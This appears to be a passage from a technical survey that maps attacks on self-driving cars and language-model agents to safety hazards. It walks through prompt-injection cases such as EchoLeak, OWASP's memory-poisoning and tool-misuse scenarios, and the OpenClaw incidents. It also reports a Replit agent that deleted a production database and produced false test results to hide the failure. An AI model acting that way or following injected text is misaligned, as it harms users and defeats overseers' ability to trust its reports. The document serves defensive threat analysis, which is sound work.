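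Adding more sensors of the same type helps with random faults, but Tsai and colleagues point out that it does not stop an attacker who knows how to fool that type. Using different types of sensor gives better protection, though not against coordinated attacks on several at once. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a study in which researchers 3D-printed a traffic cone with a shape that hid it from both camera and lidar, and the simulated car hit it.

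The rule for combining sensors also involves a trade-off. If a car brakes only when camera and lidar both report an obstacle, an attacker cannot cause an emergency stop by fooling one of them, but can prevent a necessary stop by hiding an obstacle from either. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker can cause an emergency stop by fooling one, but must hide an obstacle from both to prevent a necessary stop.

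### Failures that start in the planner

Planning margins can absorb small errors in perception, but they can also cause failures when perception is correct. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched three planners from Apollo and Autoware for situations where ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bikes, would make a car stop unnecessarily. They found nine weaknesses, seven of which could make the car stop permanently.

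An attacker can exploit the way Apollo's planner checks for a blocked lane. The planner adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to each obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if less than 2.11 metres, the width of the car, remains. If somebody leaves boxes just outside both edges of an empty lane 2.8 metres wide, the planner calculates 2.8 − (2 × 0.4) = 2.0 metres of free space and stops the car. An analyst who traced only detection errors would miss this attack, because the detector has reported the boxes correctly.

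More recent tests also show that planners make dangerous mistakes of their own. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests on Apollo and found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, such as collisions and cars that stopped unnecessarily. They traced these to 15 causes and corrected four, which eliminated the problems those four had caused. The 520 cases do not give a rate for ordinary driving, because the testing software searched for difficult situations. The version of Apollo also dates from 2021. Even so, an analyst cannot assume that a planner will make up for a detector's mistakes.

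### What researchers have attacked

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for all studies that traced attacks on learned components to a system-level failure. They found 9,748 papers from 2017 to early 2024, which they narrowed to 1,125 by journal or conference, then to 83 by title and 30 by abstract. Following citations to and from those 30 papers raised the number to 50, and they kept 21 after reading the papers in full.

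They describe each study under 12 headings. Here is how SysAdv's attack on stop signs might fit them:

| Category | SysAdv on stop signs |
|---|---|
| Application domain | Cars |
| Model under attack | YOLO detectors |
| System under attack | Simulated car with Apollo's planner |
| Attack scenario | Approaching a stop sign on a sunny day |
| Attacked target | The sign |
| Attacker's capability | Sticking a printed pattern on the sign |
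| Attack type | Evasion |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything about the detector |
| Attack and error specificity | One kind of object, one kind of error |
| Failure specificity | One particular failure |
| Model-level result | The detector misses the sign |
| System-level result | The car crosses the stop line |

They also distinguish three positions for the attacker and list studies for each. An outside attacker changes the surroundings or interferes with the sensors (12 studies). An inside attacker at run time changes the model's input directly, for example with malware (six studies). An inside attacker at training time changes the training data (three studies). One study is in both inside groups, and another, which put a pattern on the back of a truck, is in none of the three.

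The assessors disagreed about some classifications before settling them, and at least one still looks wrong. They list SysAdv as an inside attack at run time, although in their appendix they describe an attacker who puts patches on stop signs. An analyst who copied the classification would look for malware in the car and overlook attackers who tamper with signs.

Eighteen of the studies concern cars and three concern drones, and one of the drone studies also covers cars. Thirteen examine attacks on perception, seven on end-to-end models, and one on prediction and planning. None examines an attack on a learned localisation or control component. Most of the tests took place in simulators.

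These gaps do not show that localisation and control are safe. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that localisation may be missing because it is hard to simulate faithfully. They also left out attacks that do not target a learned model. Zhang and colleagues include several of these, which use false satellite signals or laser pulses to corrupt a car's estimated position and send it off the road.

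The selection also makes attacks look more successful than they are. Only studies that reported a system-level failure were included, so the sample of 21 omits attacks that fooled a detector but had no further effect. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often component-level errors lead to failures.

The findings on sensor fusion also need careful interpretation. Ten of the studies involve systems with several types of sensor, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that such systems remain vulnerable. But SysAdv and SlowTrack, which are among the ten because they used Apollo, attack only camera perception. The traffic cone attack is much better evidence because it had to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

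### Estimating the chance of a hazard

The earlier estimate of successful attacks per year, n × r × s, stopped at the component. To continue to the hazard, an analyst can divide the route into four events:

- E: the car meets the attack
- C: the component makes the intended error
- S: the error survives tracking and sensor fusion and reaches the planner
- H: the car enters a hazardous state

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first: P(E and C) = P(E) × P(C | E). Applying the same rule twice more gives

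P(E, C, S and H) = P(E) × P(C | E) × P(S | E, C) × P(H | E, C, S)

Take the stickers on the stop sign, with invented values. The car passes the sign while the stickers are in place with probability 0.9, and the detector then misses the sign with probability 0.8. The tracker and the stored map fail to correct the error with probability 0.2. The car then enters the junction without stopping with probability 0.5, since in other cases it stops for a vehicle in front or the driver brakes. The result is

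0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.072

Out of 1,000 planned journeys past the sign, the car meets the stickers on 900, misses the sign on 720 of those, fails to correct the error on 144 and runs the sign on 72. The chance of a collision is lower, because somebody also has to be crossing. The figure of 72 covers only this path to the hazard, so the analyst has to consider others separately, such as a fault in the planner.

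Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes the earlier events into account. Multiplying probabilities measured separately for each component assumes that the events are independent, and they often are not. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian 10% of the time. Both would miss the pedestrian 1% of the time if the misses were independent, but 10% of the time if both sensors fail only in the same thick fog.

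Attackers can make failure more likely by choosing the conditions. Wan and colleagues note that an attacker could cause an emergency stop on a motorway ramp or block the road outside a fire station. In the stop-sign example, an attacker might pick a junction that is missing from the stored map and usually has no queue. If this raised the third probability to 0.6 and the fourth to 0.9, with the same stickers and detector, the result would be 0.39, more than five times as high.

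The probability that an error survives also depends on the attack. In the SysAdv tests at 25 miles per hour, the original RP2 attack succeeded against the detector 71% of the time but never made the car run the sign. The improved attack succeeded against the detector 88% of the time and made the car run the sign in every test. The tracker, planner and brakes were the same in both cases, so a survival probability measured with the first attack would have been badly wrong for the second. A mapping that gives a survival probability should therefore state the attack, speed, braking rate and tracker settings used to measure it.

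## Why do attacks on language-model agents cross components?

In a self-driving car, the tracker or planner can often make up for a detector's mistake. In a language-model agent, the later components may instead act on whatever the earlier ones pass to them. For example, a sentence in a supplier's email can change the model's decision, and a payment tool can then carry out that decision while working as designed.

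### How text becomes an action

At each step, an agent's program combines the developers' instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, notes from memory and the results of earlier tool calls into one long prompt, so the model receives instructions and data together. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary because assumptions about what to trust build up there unnoticed.

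The program repeats the planning step after every tool call, so a web page the agent has just opened becomes part of the material it plans from. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion", where a principal is a party whose words the system acts on. Outside content should be the least trusted principal, yet it returns to the planner as if it had authority. According to Chu, training a model to refuse harmful requests is only a partial remedy because developers do that training on single exchanges. An attack on an agent may take many steps, each harmless on its own.

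### Three places to record

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack based on EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker emails a hidden instruction to someone at a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread, the assistant sends earlier emails and attachments outside the company, without anyone having to click on anything.

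An analyst could assign this attack to the inbox, the language model or the email tool. Each answer would be correct, but each would leave out two places where a security control might work. It is better to record all of them:

- the entry point, where hostile text or data gets in
- the place of action, which is the component that does something wrong as a result
- the place of effect, where the unwanted change or loss happens

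The pharmacy table combined the last two in one column, with entries such as "language model, then draft order". Separating them is useful because one entry point can lead to many effects. In version 1.1 of its guide to agent threats (December 2025), OWASP works through an office assistant with access to a user's emails, files and calendar. Here are five of its examples, all of which start with a prompt injection in something the assistant reads:

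| OWASP's name | What happens | Place of action | Place of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Poisoning | The assistant stores an instruction to leak data | Memory | Every later session |
| Tool Misuse | The assistant finds private data and puts them in a calendar invitation to the attacker | Language model, calendar tool | The attacker's calendar |
| Identity Spoofing | The assistant corrupts customer records in the user's name | Language model, database tool | Customer database |
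| Human Manipulation | The assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's | Language model | A transfer that the user makes |
| Unexpected Code Execution | The assistant runs malicious code | Code-running tool | The computer that runs the assistant |

OWASP lists 11 threats to this assistant, and eight of them have an example that begins with prompt injection. A team that scored the eight separately could misjudge the total risk. Suppose each has a 10% chance of succeeding in a year. If they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If all eight depend on the same injection getting past an email filter, the chance is 10%, but an attacker who gets through can attempt all eight.

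Recording the three places also helps a team decide where to put its controls. Suppose the invoice agent reads text from its mailbox, the supplier records, its memory and the web, and can do harm through bank payments and outgoing emails. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 routes from a source of text to a harmful action. A filter on the mailbox covers two of them, while a check on payments covers four.

The entry point may also lie outside the running system. OWASP describes how an attacker added an instruction to wipe the user's system to the code repository of Amazon's Q programming agent. Amazon unknowingly published the change in an update. The instruction did not work as intended, but a filter on users' messages would not have caught it.

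### Memory, tools and borrowed authority

An attack through memory can take effect weeks after it enters the system. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) divides the use of memory into three stages: the agent writes an entry, later retrieves it, and then applies it to a task. An attacker can make the agent write a false entry just by talking to it. Many agents retrieve entries by similarity of meaning, so an innocent question on the same subject can retrieve the false entry.

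In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker plants an incorrect refund policy in the shared memory of a customer service system. Other agents consult the policy and issue refunds they shouldn't. An investigator looking at one of those refunds would see only an ordinary customer request, unless the system had recorded where each memory entry came from.

Memory poisoning does not always require a hidden instruction. OWASP also describes an agent that checks expense claims and adapts to past cases. An attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims, which the agent flags at first but eventually accepts as normal. Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent this, because the attacker supplies only data.

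Tool misuse is difficult to stop with permissions because, by OWASP's definition, the agent stays within them. In one scenario, an attacker manipulates a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one. The agent is allowed to reserve seats, so the system needs a limit on the number. In another, a customer service agent combines two permitted actions: it looks up valuable customers' records, then emails the records out. An analyst who examined each tool alone might consider both safe, so it is worth listing which tools can read private data and which can send data outside, then checking every pair.

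A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and misuses it on that person's behalf. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a programming assistant with a powerful access token for the code-hosting site GitHub. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover between tasks. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and the agent uses the token to make private code public.

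Write A for the actions the agent may perform and U for those the requester may perform. The danger lies in actions that belong to A but not to U. OWASP recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and checking whether whoever submits a prompt may do what it asks. In effect, the agent should perform an action a only if

a ∈ A ∩ U

This rule would stop the attacker in the GitHub example, who has no right to change the repository, but not the EchoLeak attack, because Copilot was working for an employee who was allowed to read the emails. To block that attack with permissions, the program would have to detect that the instruction to send the emails came from a stranger's message, which it cannot do reliably once everything is in one prompt.

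### Errors that spread

In what OWASP calls "cascading hallucinations", an agent's memory, its tools or other agents reinforce a false output. Sotiropoulos describes a group of security agents in which one mistakes normal network traffic for the start of an attack. The others accept the alert, isolate parts of the network and shut down services, which causes an outage although nobody attacked the company.

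Adding more agents helps only if they check each other's work. If three agents in turn each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, the error gets past all of them with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. If each agent instead treats the previous one's output as already confirmed, the probability is close to 1.

A hostile instruction can spread in the same way. In OWASP's "infectious backdoor" scenario, one compromised agent in a financial system puts malicious logic in its output. Other agents read the output and adopt the logic, until it affects how the whole group approves transactions. OWASP recommends cryptographic authentication for messages between agents, which would stop an outsider from forging them. But a compromised agent can still send properly signed messages, so the receiver must check the content too.

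Many of OWASP's scenarios are hypothetical. Baek and colleagues point out that surveys and frameworks can include threats that no one has systematically tested on working agents.

### OWASP's assignment to components

In its July 2025 guide, OWASP also assigns threats to its six key components. Security Careers Help summarises the assignment as follows:

| Component | Threats |
|---|---|
| Language model | Cascading Hallucinations, Intent Breaking, Misaligned Behaviours, Human Manipulation |
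| Orchestration | Intent Breaking, Repudiation, Identity Spoofing, Overwhelming Human-in-the-Loop, Rogue Agents |
| Reasoning and planning | Cascading Hallucinations, Intent Breaking, Repudiation |
| Memory | Memory Poisoning, Privilege Compromise, Cascading Hallucinations |
| Tool integration | Tool Misuse, Privilege Compromise, Unexpected Code Execution |
| Operational environment | Tool Misuse, Privilege Compromise, Resource Overload, Unexpected Code Execution |

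"Intent Breaking" means changing an agent's goals or plans, and "Overwhelming Human-in-the-Loop" means flooding human reviewers with requests until they approve them carelessly. Six of the 13 threats in the table appear under more than one component, so the guide allows for some crossing. But the table does not distinguish where a threat enters from where it acts or has its effect.

Tool Misuse appears under tool integration and the operational environment but not under the language model, even though OWASP defines it as manipulating an agent through deceptive prompts. In the 500-seat example, the booking tool works correctly and the model chooses the wrong number. An engineer responsible for the model who read only the first row would not see Tool Misuse listed, though Intent Breaking covers some of the same attacks. The assignment makes more sense as a list of places for controls, since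 a developer could set a seat limit in the booking tool.

Memory Poisoning appears only under memory, which is correct if an attacker edits the stored file directly. If the false entry arrives in an email, the attack also passes through the model, which reads the email and selects what to store. Encrypting the file would help against the direct attack but not against the email. A mapping should therefore contain two rows for memory poisoning, one for each entry point.

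The table also omits four of the 17 threats in version 1.1. One threat about protocols between agents and another about supply chains may be missing because the guide came out five months before that version. The other two are poisoned communication within groups of agents and people exploiting how those agents delegate work.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) assesses OWASP's agent documents as a set and finds strong coverage of memory poisoning, tool supply chains, communication between agents and approval workflows. It finds gaps in their coverage of agents that keep learning while in use, specialised planners (such as those that search through many possible sequences of actions) and attacks on graphics processors. A team whose system involves any of these will need other sources.

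### A network-monitoring agent

Zambare and colleagues applied MAESTRO's seven layers to the network-monitoring agent described earlier. They listed ten threats and gave each a primary layer and other layers it could affect. They then scored each threat with the formula

R = P × I × E

where P is likelihood, I is impact and E is exploitability, all on a scale from 1 to 3. Resource exhaustion was the only threat to receive the maximum of 27. Knowledge base poisoning scored 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, which was the joint lowest.

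They tested both. For resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The agent normally updated its dashboard every seven or eight seconds, but under attack the interval rose to more than 13 seconds. The paper also says that the interval grew "about 13 times", which would be more than a minute and a half. The smaller figure is more plausible because it agrees with the delay of five to six seconds the paper reports.

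To poison the knowledge base, researchers manually added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file, which the agent uses to decide how long to record network traffic when it notices something unusual. A typical recording lasted 34 seconds. With the false records in place, the agent judged the network to be under serious threat and recorded for much longer. The files were so large that they slowed detection and used up processing power and memory.

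Poisoning had therefore led to resource exhaustion, a connection that the mapping had missed. Both of the paper's threat tables show knowledge base poisoning spreading from the data layer to the model and agent framework layers, but not to deployment and infrastructure, the primary layer for resource exhaustion. The low score is also hard to reconcile with the test. Zambare and colleagues rated the threat as difficult to exploit, but after the test they called it a "low-effort, high-impact" attack. With an exploitability of 3, it would have tied for first place.

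The two threat tables also give different primary layers for four of the ten threats. For example, one table puts supply chain compromise under security and compliance, while the other puts it under data operations. A team that assigned controls by layer would protect different layers depending on which table it used.

The tests show that both attacks can slow this agent down. They are weaker evidence for MAESTRO, because nobody applied STRIDE or another method to the same agent to see whether it would find the same problems. The agent ran on a single machine, and neither test involved prompt injection. Zambare and colleagues proposed defences such as isolating memory but did not measure how well these worked.

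### The OpenClaw incidents

MITRE (2026) started from incidents instead. In February it published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on a user's own computer and accounts without continuous supervision. MITRE broke four incidents from the previous weeks into ATLAS techniques and drew the routes as a graph. Divided into the three places, they look like this:

| Incident | Entry point | Place of action | Place of effect |
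|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed controls | Hundreds of control interfaces open to the internet | Configuration file, and skills called through the chat window | Passwords for connected services, and full control of the agent's container |
| Poisoned skill | A public registry of add-ons, called skills | Language model, which follows a prompt hidden in the skill | Code running on the user's computer |
| Malicious link | A web page that takes milliseconds to attack | The agent's settings | Commands running on the user's computer, outside the container |
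| Hostile web page | A page that the agent reads | Language model, which calls a command tool and so alters its own future prompts | Continuing remote control by the attacker |

In the last incident, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer wrote text that imitated the special markers OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model then treated part of a web page as if it came from the system.

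MITRE also lists the design weaknesses behind the techniques. OpenClaw stores web pages, user commands and the output of skills in the same memory, without assigning them a trust level or an expiry date. The same agent reads untrusted material and performs powerful actions. MITRE's table repeats several of these weaknesses under different techniques, so counting its rows would overestimate the number of separate problems. For example, instructions hidden in search results, messages and skills appear in three rows, two for getting into the system and one for making it act.

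MITRE's OpenClaw investigation aimed to find the techniques on which many attacks depend, which Sundar (2026) calls "chokepoint techniques" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. According to MITRE's report, the most common are direct and indirect prompt injection, calling the agent's tools, and changing the agent's configuration.

A common technique is not necessarily a chokepoint, however. Let Pᵢ be the set of steps in attack i, and X the set of steps that the defenders can block. They stop every attack only if

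X ∩ Pᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

and the attacker has no other way round the blocked step. Prompts played a part in three of the four incidents. In MITRE's summary of the malicious link, the web page changes the agent's settings directly, so a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped it. Running commands is a better candidate, because all four attackers could do so by the end. Even there, blocking commands would not have protected the passwords in the exposed configuration files.

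The attacker with the malicious link could change the settings so that commands no longer needed the user's approval. For approval to work as a defence, it would have to be enforced somewhere that the agent's own configuration cannot change. MITRE had not yet found a mitigation for configuration changes, which it lists as "Still Under Investigation", although they were one of the most common techniques.

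The evidence also has limits. Security researchers carried out all four incidents within a ten-day period, and the most common techniques may be the ones they found most interesting to demonstrate. MITRE describes seven new techniques as unique to OpenClaw but also reports that people have used all the techniques elsewhere, so developers of other agents should probably check for them too.

### Harm without an outside attacker

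An agent can cause the same damage without an attacker. OWASP describes how a programming agent made by Replit invented a database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

Human mistakes can let an attack cross from one component to another. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems in July's disclosed cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. A mapping of the agent alone would omit that connection.

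Catalogues handle such cases inconsistently. Version 1.1 of OWASP's catalogue classifies the Replit incident as a supply chain attack, although it attributes the incident to poor separation of test and production systems, unsandboxed tools, and unvalidated prompts. A month later, Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, used the same incident as the example of a rogue agent. OWASP also defines "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" as arising "without direct malicious input", but its example for the office assistant begins with an attacker's prompt injection.

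These inconsistencies matter because a team may use the category to choose a response. Someone who looked up the Replit incident under supply chains would find advice about signing software and tracking its origin, neither of which would have kept the agent away from the production database.

### Is the model a source of threats?

These cases raise the question of whether a mapping should list the model as a source of threats as well as a target. Supporters can point out that if every row begins with an outside attacker, the Replit incident has no place in the mapping. Treating the model as a possible source prompts an analyst to ask what it could do with its permissions without an attacker's interference. In its guidance on securing AI, Google considers manipulation and misalignment together, noting that the risk from either grows with what an agent can do on its own.

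Thinking of the model only as a victim can also affect which controls a team trusts, because an analyst may not ask whether the model's reports are reliable. Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in one task out of 10,000, and a reviewer misses one such mistake in 20. If the agent's and reviewer's errors are independent, a mistake gets through once in 200,000 tasks. But if the reviewer relies on the agent's own report, and the agent reports success after every such mistake, a mistake gets through once in 10,000 tasks.

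The opposing view is that a threat model describes an attacker's aims, knowledge and access, and "aims" may not be the right word for a language model that has made an error. Sotiropoulos calls the Replit agent rogue but cautions that deceptive behaviour is "not a Terminator movie". Blaming the model can also distract from ordinary engineering faults. The Replit agent could delete the database only because somebody had given it access, whatever led it to do so. On this view, a team should record the event as an accident and fix the permissions.

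The argument against attributing aims to a model is a good reason for careful wording, but not for leaving the row out. The definition of threat used here already includes accidents, so an analyst can name the model as the origin without deciding whether it erred or pursued a goal that nobody wanted. Here are two such rows for the invoice agent:

| Origin | Entry point | Place of action | Place of effect | Security control |
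|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster posing as a supplier | Mailbox | Language model, which follows an instruction to pay at once | Bank payment | Require a matching purchase order |
| The model, with no outside attacker | None | Language model, which mistakes a price quotation for an invoice | Bank payment | Require a matching purchase order |

The same control works in both rows as long as the agent cannot create purchase orders itself. An analyst who considered only the fraudster might not think to check whether it can.

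## How are attacks connected to safety hazards?

An analyst can connect an attack to a hazard by starting with the attack and working forward to its consequences, or by starting with the hazard and working backward to its possible causes.

Analysts can connect attacks to hazards by working forward from an attack or backward from a hazard. Suppose the hazard is that a car reaches a stop line too fast to stop. An analyst working forward from stickers on the stop sign would follow the error through the detector, the tracker and the planner. An analyst working backward would list everything that could leave the car moving too fast, such as a missed sign, a wrong speed reading or weak brakes, and then look for causes of each. This could uncover an attack the first analyst never considered, such as a device that sends false speed readings. Working forward can uncover hazards that nobody had listed.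 For example, an analyst thinking about fake signs might realise that a stop sign beside a motorway could make the car brake in fast traffic.

Safety standards recommend combining the two directions to reduce the chance of missing something, as Steiner and Liggesmeyer point out in *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account*. (CFTs are component fault trees, a kind of diagram for working backward.)

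### Failure modes and threat modes

The best-known forward method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US Department of Defense developed in the 1950s to make military equipment more reliable. The analyst divides the system into components and lists the ways each can fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst records the cause, effect, severity and, where possible, frequency.

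Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, add attacks to the same worksheet and call the result FMVEA, where the V stands for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability takes the place of the failure cause, and a "threat mode", which is one of the six STRIDE categories, takes the place of the failure mode. The analyst also names a threat agent, because a weakness does no harm until somebody exploits it. Here is how a car's camera might appear in such a worksheet:

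| | Failure | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cause or vulnerability | A software fault stops the camera from sending new frames | The planner's computer does not check where frames come from |
| Threat agent | None | Somebody who has fitted a device to the camera cable |
| Mode | Frozen image | Tampering: old frames replace new ones |
| Effect | The car keeps driving towards a pedestrian who has stepped into the road | The same |

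Because the effect is the same, the team has to work out its severity only once.

In FMVEA, the analyst scores the probability of an attack by adding four ratings, each from 1 to 3: the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how easily someone can reach the system, and how familiar its technology is. The analyst then multiplies this total, which runs from 4 to 12, by the severity to get a risk number, according to *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017).

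Schmittner and colleagues designed the scale for industrial equipment, and it suits cameras less well. A system with no network connection gets 1 for reachability, while one on a public network gets 3. An offline car would therefore get the lowest reachability rating, even though anyone on the pavement can show its camera an altered sign.

Schmittner and colleagues also warn that they have not calibrated the scores against failure probabilities, so a score of 9 does not correspond to any particular failure rate. When they looked for data, they found an experiment in which the security company Trend Micro connected imitation industrial systems to the internet and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days, after filtering out automated ones. They advise using such figures only as a rough guide.

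A worksheet that covers components one at a time can miss harm that occurs only when two events combine. Fault trees are better at showing such combinations.

### Fault trees joined to attack trees

A fault tree has the same AND and OR gates as Schneier's attack tree, but its top event is a system failure and its bottom events are faults. The analyst starts at the top and works backward. In an attack-fault tree, some of the bottom events are attack steps.

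Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, give the example of a drone that searches fields for animals before harvest. It could crash into a person because of a damaged rotor, a miscalculated path or control messages that don't arrive. The messages could be lost because of a poor connection or because an attacker floods the drone's software with traffic. The attacker must first identify the component that receives the messages and then generate enough traffic to flood it.

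Take these invented probabilities for one flight:

- damaged rotor: 0.001
- miscalculated path: 0.002
- poor connection: 0.004
- attacker identifies the component: 0.5
- attacker then generates enough traffic: 0.2

The two attack steps meet at an AND gate, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The other gates are OR gates. If each event at the bottom is enough to cause a crash and the faults and the attack are independent, the probability of a crash is

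1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.9) ≈ 0.106

Without the attack, the probability would be about 0.007. The figure of 0.106 applies only to a flight that somebody tries to attack. If that happens on one flight in 1,000, the overall probability is about 0.0071, barely more than from faults alone. The result depends mostly on how often people attack drones, which is the figure the analyst is least likely to know.

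Pekaric and colleagues built a tool that generates such trees from a drone's software and public databases of known vulnerabilities. It estimates the chance of each attack from a public score that predicts whether anyone will exploit the vulnerability. Some trees had hundreds of nodes, and the largest had 990, which would be tedious to draw by hand. However, the tool cannot include attacks that are missing from the databases. One expert who reviewed the tool pointed this out, and Pekaric and colleagues agree that mechanical attacks need other methods. The databases probably also lack attacks such as putting stickers on a road sign.

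Steiner and Liggesmeyer rate attack steps as low, medium or high instead of assigning probabilities to attacks. They argue that the steps of an attack are not independent, because someone who has managed the first will almost certainly try the second. Companies also keep many successful attacks secret, so there is little data. An AND gate takes the lowest rating among its inputs, since the hardest step limits the attack, and an OR gate takes the highest, since an attacker will choose the easiest route.

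They applied this to a pump that gives patients painkillers. The top event was a wrong dose with no alarm. They found seven minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the top event. Six contained only faults, and the most probable of those had a probability of 10⁻⁷. The seventh was an attack, in which someone plugs a cable into the pump and uses a remote-access service that has no password. They rated both steps high. The pump's overall rating was therefore about 10⁻⁷ for faults and "high" for attacks. An engineer who saw only the fault rating would think the pump was very safe.

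Separating the two kinds of event lets an analyst ask the question in *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025), "Is a cyberattack alone sufficient to cause system failure"? For the pump, an attack alone is sufficient. Steiner and Liggesmeyer recommend changing such designs so that the attack works only if a component also fails. For example, a separate device could limit the flow of the drug. The probability of the attack and the device's failure occurring together can then be no higher than the probability of the device failing.

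That limit is less reassuring if the attacker can see when a component has failed. Suppose the limiter is broken 1% of the time. An attack at a random moment has at most a 1% chance of working, but an attacker who can read the pump's fault display can wait until the limiter is broken.

*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) shows that an attacker who can see which components have failed can achieve the same chance of success at a lower cost. In its example, a system has two components, each with a 0.5 chance of failing. The attacker can shut down the system by attacking a failed component, and each attack costs 10. An attacker who cannot see the failures must attack both components, at a cost of 20, to succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. An attacker who can see them attacks one failed component, or does nothing if neither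 has failed. This also succeeds with probability 0.75, but costs at most 10 and 7.5 on average. An attack-fault tree should therefore record what the attacker can observe, and when.

### Unsafe control actions

Harm can also occur when no component has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that every part of a control loop can work properly and still produce an unsafe action in some conditions. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) deals with such cases by treating safety as a problem of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the later steps in detail. The whole procedure is:

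1. List the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with its commands and feedback.
3. For each command, identify when it would be unsafe. These cases are called unsafe control actions.
4. Work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe control action, or that could stop a safe command from having its effect.

Take an automated car approaching a stationary vehicle. The loss is that someone is injured, and the hazard is that the car is too close to the vehicle to stop. The driving software sends commands to the brakes and receives feedback from the camera and the wheel-speed sensors. From the feedback, it maintains an estimate of its own speed and of what is on the road ahead. A brake command can be unsafe in four ways:

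| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The software never brakes for the stationary vehicle |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The software brakes hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software starts braking when the car is already too close |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software releases the brakes while the car is still approaching the vehicle |

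Consider the last example, in which the software releases the brakes too soon. STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed, extends the analysis to security, so the analyst looks for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones:

| Scenario | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| The software loses track of the vehicle and concludes that the road is clear | Low sun washes out the camera image | Somebody has put a pattern on the vehicle that hides it from the detector |
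| The software concludes that the car has already stopped | A faulty sensor reports a speed of zero | A device on the car's internal network sends false speeds |
| The software keeps braking, but the command does not reach the brakes | A connector comes loose | Malicious software floods the internal network |

In the third scenario the software does nothing wrong, so an analyst who looked only for bad decisions would miss it.

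The analyst then writes a safety constraint for each scenario. For the first, the constraint might be that the car must not release the brakes until the camera and a second kind of sensor agree that the road is clear. This would help against both the sun and the pattern, so the team can adopt it without knowing which is more likely. It would not help against false speeds or a flooded network.

STPA does not rank the scenarios by probability. It also depends on people who know the system well enough to recognise a problem, as Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues note in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (2021), a survey of 14 ways to analyse safety and security together.

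### Errors in learned components

Learned components complicate all these methods because engineers often cannot write down exactly what the component should do. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, therefore sort dangerous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers would have expected them from testing. They call the four combinations hazard contribution modes:

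| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Software correctly measures the distance to old lane markings that no longer apply, and steers the car into the next lane | Software places the lane boundary too far away because its developers did not allow for sensor errors |
| Unexpected | A drone banks left to avoid an aircraft, as its training rewarded, when the rules of the air require both to bank right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

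FMEA could overlook the examples in the "accurate" column because the component in them has not failed. Smith and colleagues list adversarial changes to the input as one cause of expected outputs with errors. An attacker could also exploit the accurate modes, for example by painting a new lane line that the software measures correctly. Smith and colleagues do not claim that their list of causes is complete, and they leave interactions between components to other methods.

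*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) adds time to the analysis. Its error model, STEAM, describes sequences of errors, such as a detector repeatedly missing an object. Its method, MoSAFE, works backward from dangerous behaviour by the car to the error sequences in each component that could cause it.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima applied this approach to a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second and brakes gently at 1 m/s², so it needs 15²/2 = 112.5 metres and 15 seconds to stop, or 150 frames at one frame every 0.1 seconds. If something interrupts the braking, the car can brake harder afterwards, up to 8 m/s². They calculated that the car will not hit the vehicle if the interruptions add up to less than about 1.97 seconds.

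They then worked back through the software. The planner interrupts the braking when the tracker reports that the road is clear. The tracker can make up for some of the detector's misses but never adds any. A detector that misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames therefore cannot cause a collision in this way, and one that misses it in fewer than 35 cannot cause a collision in the most severe injury class.

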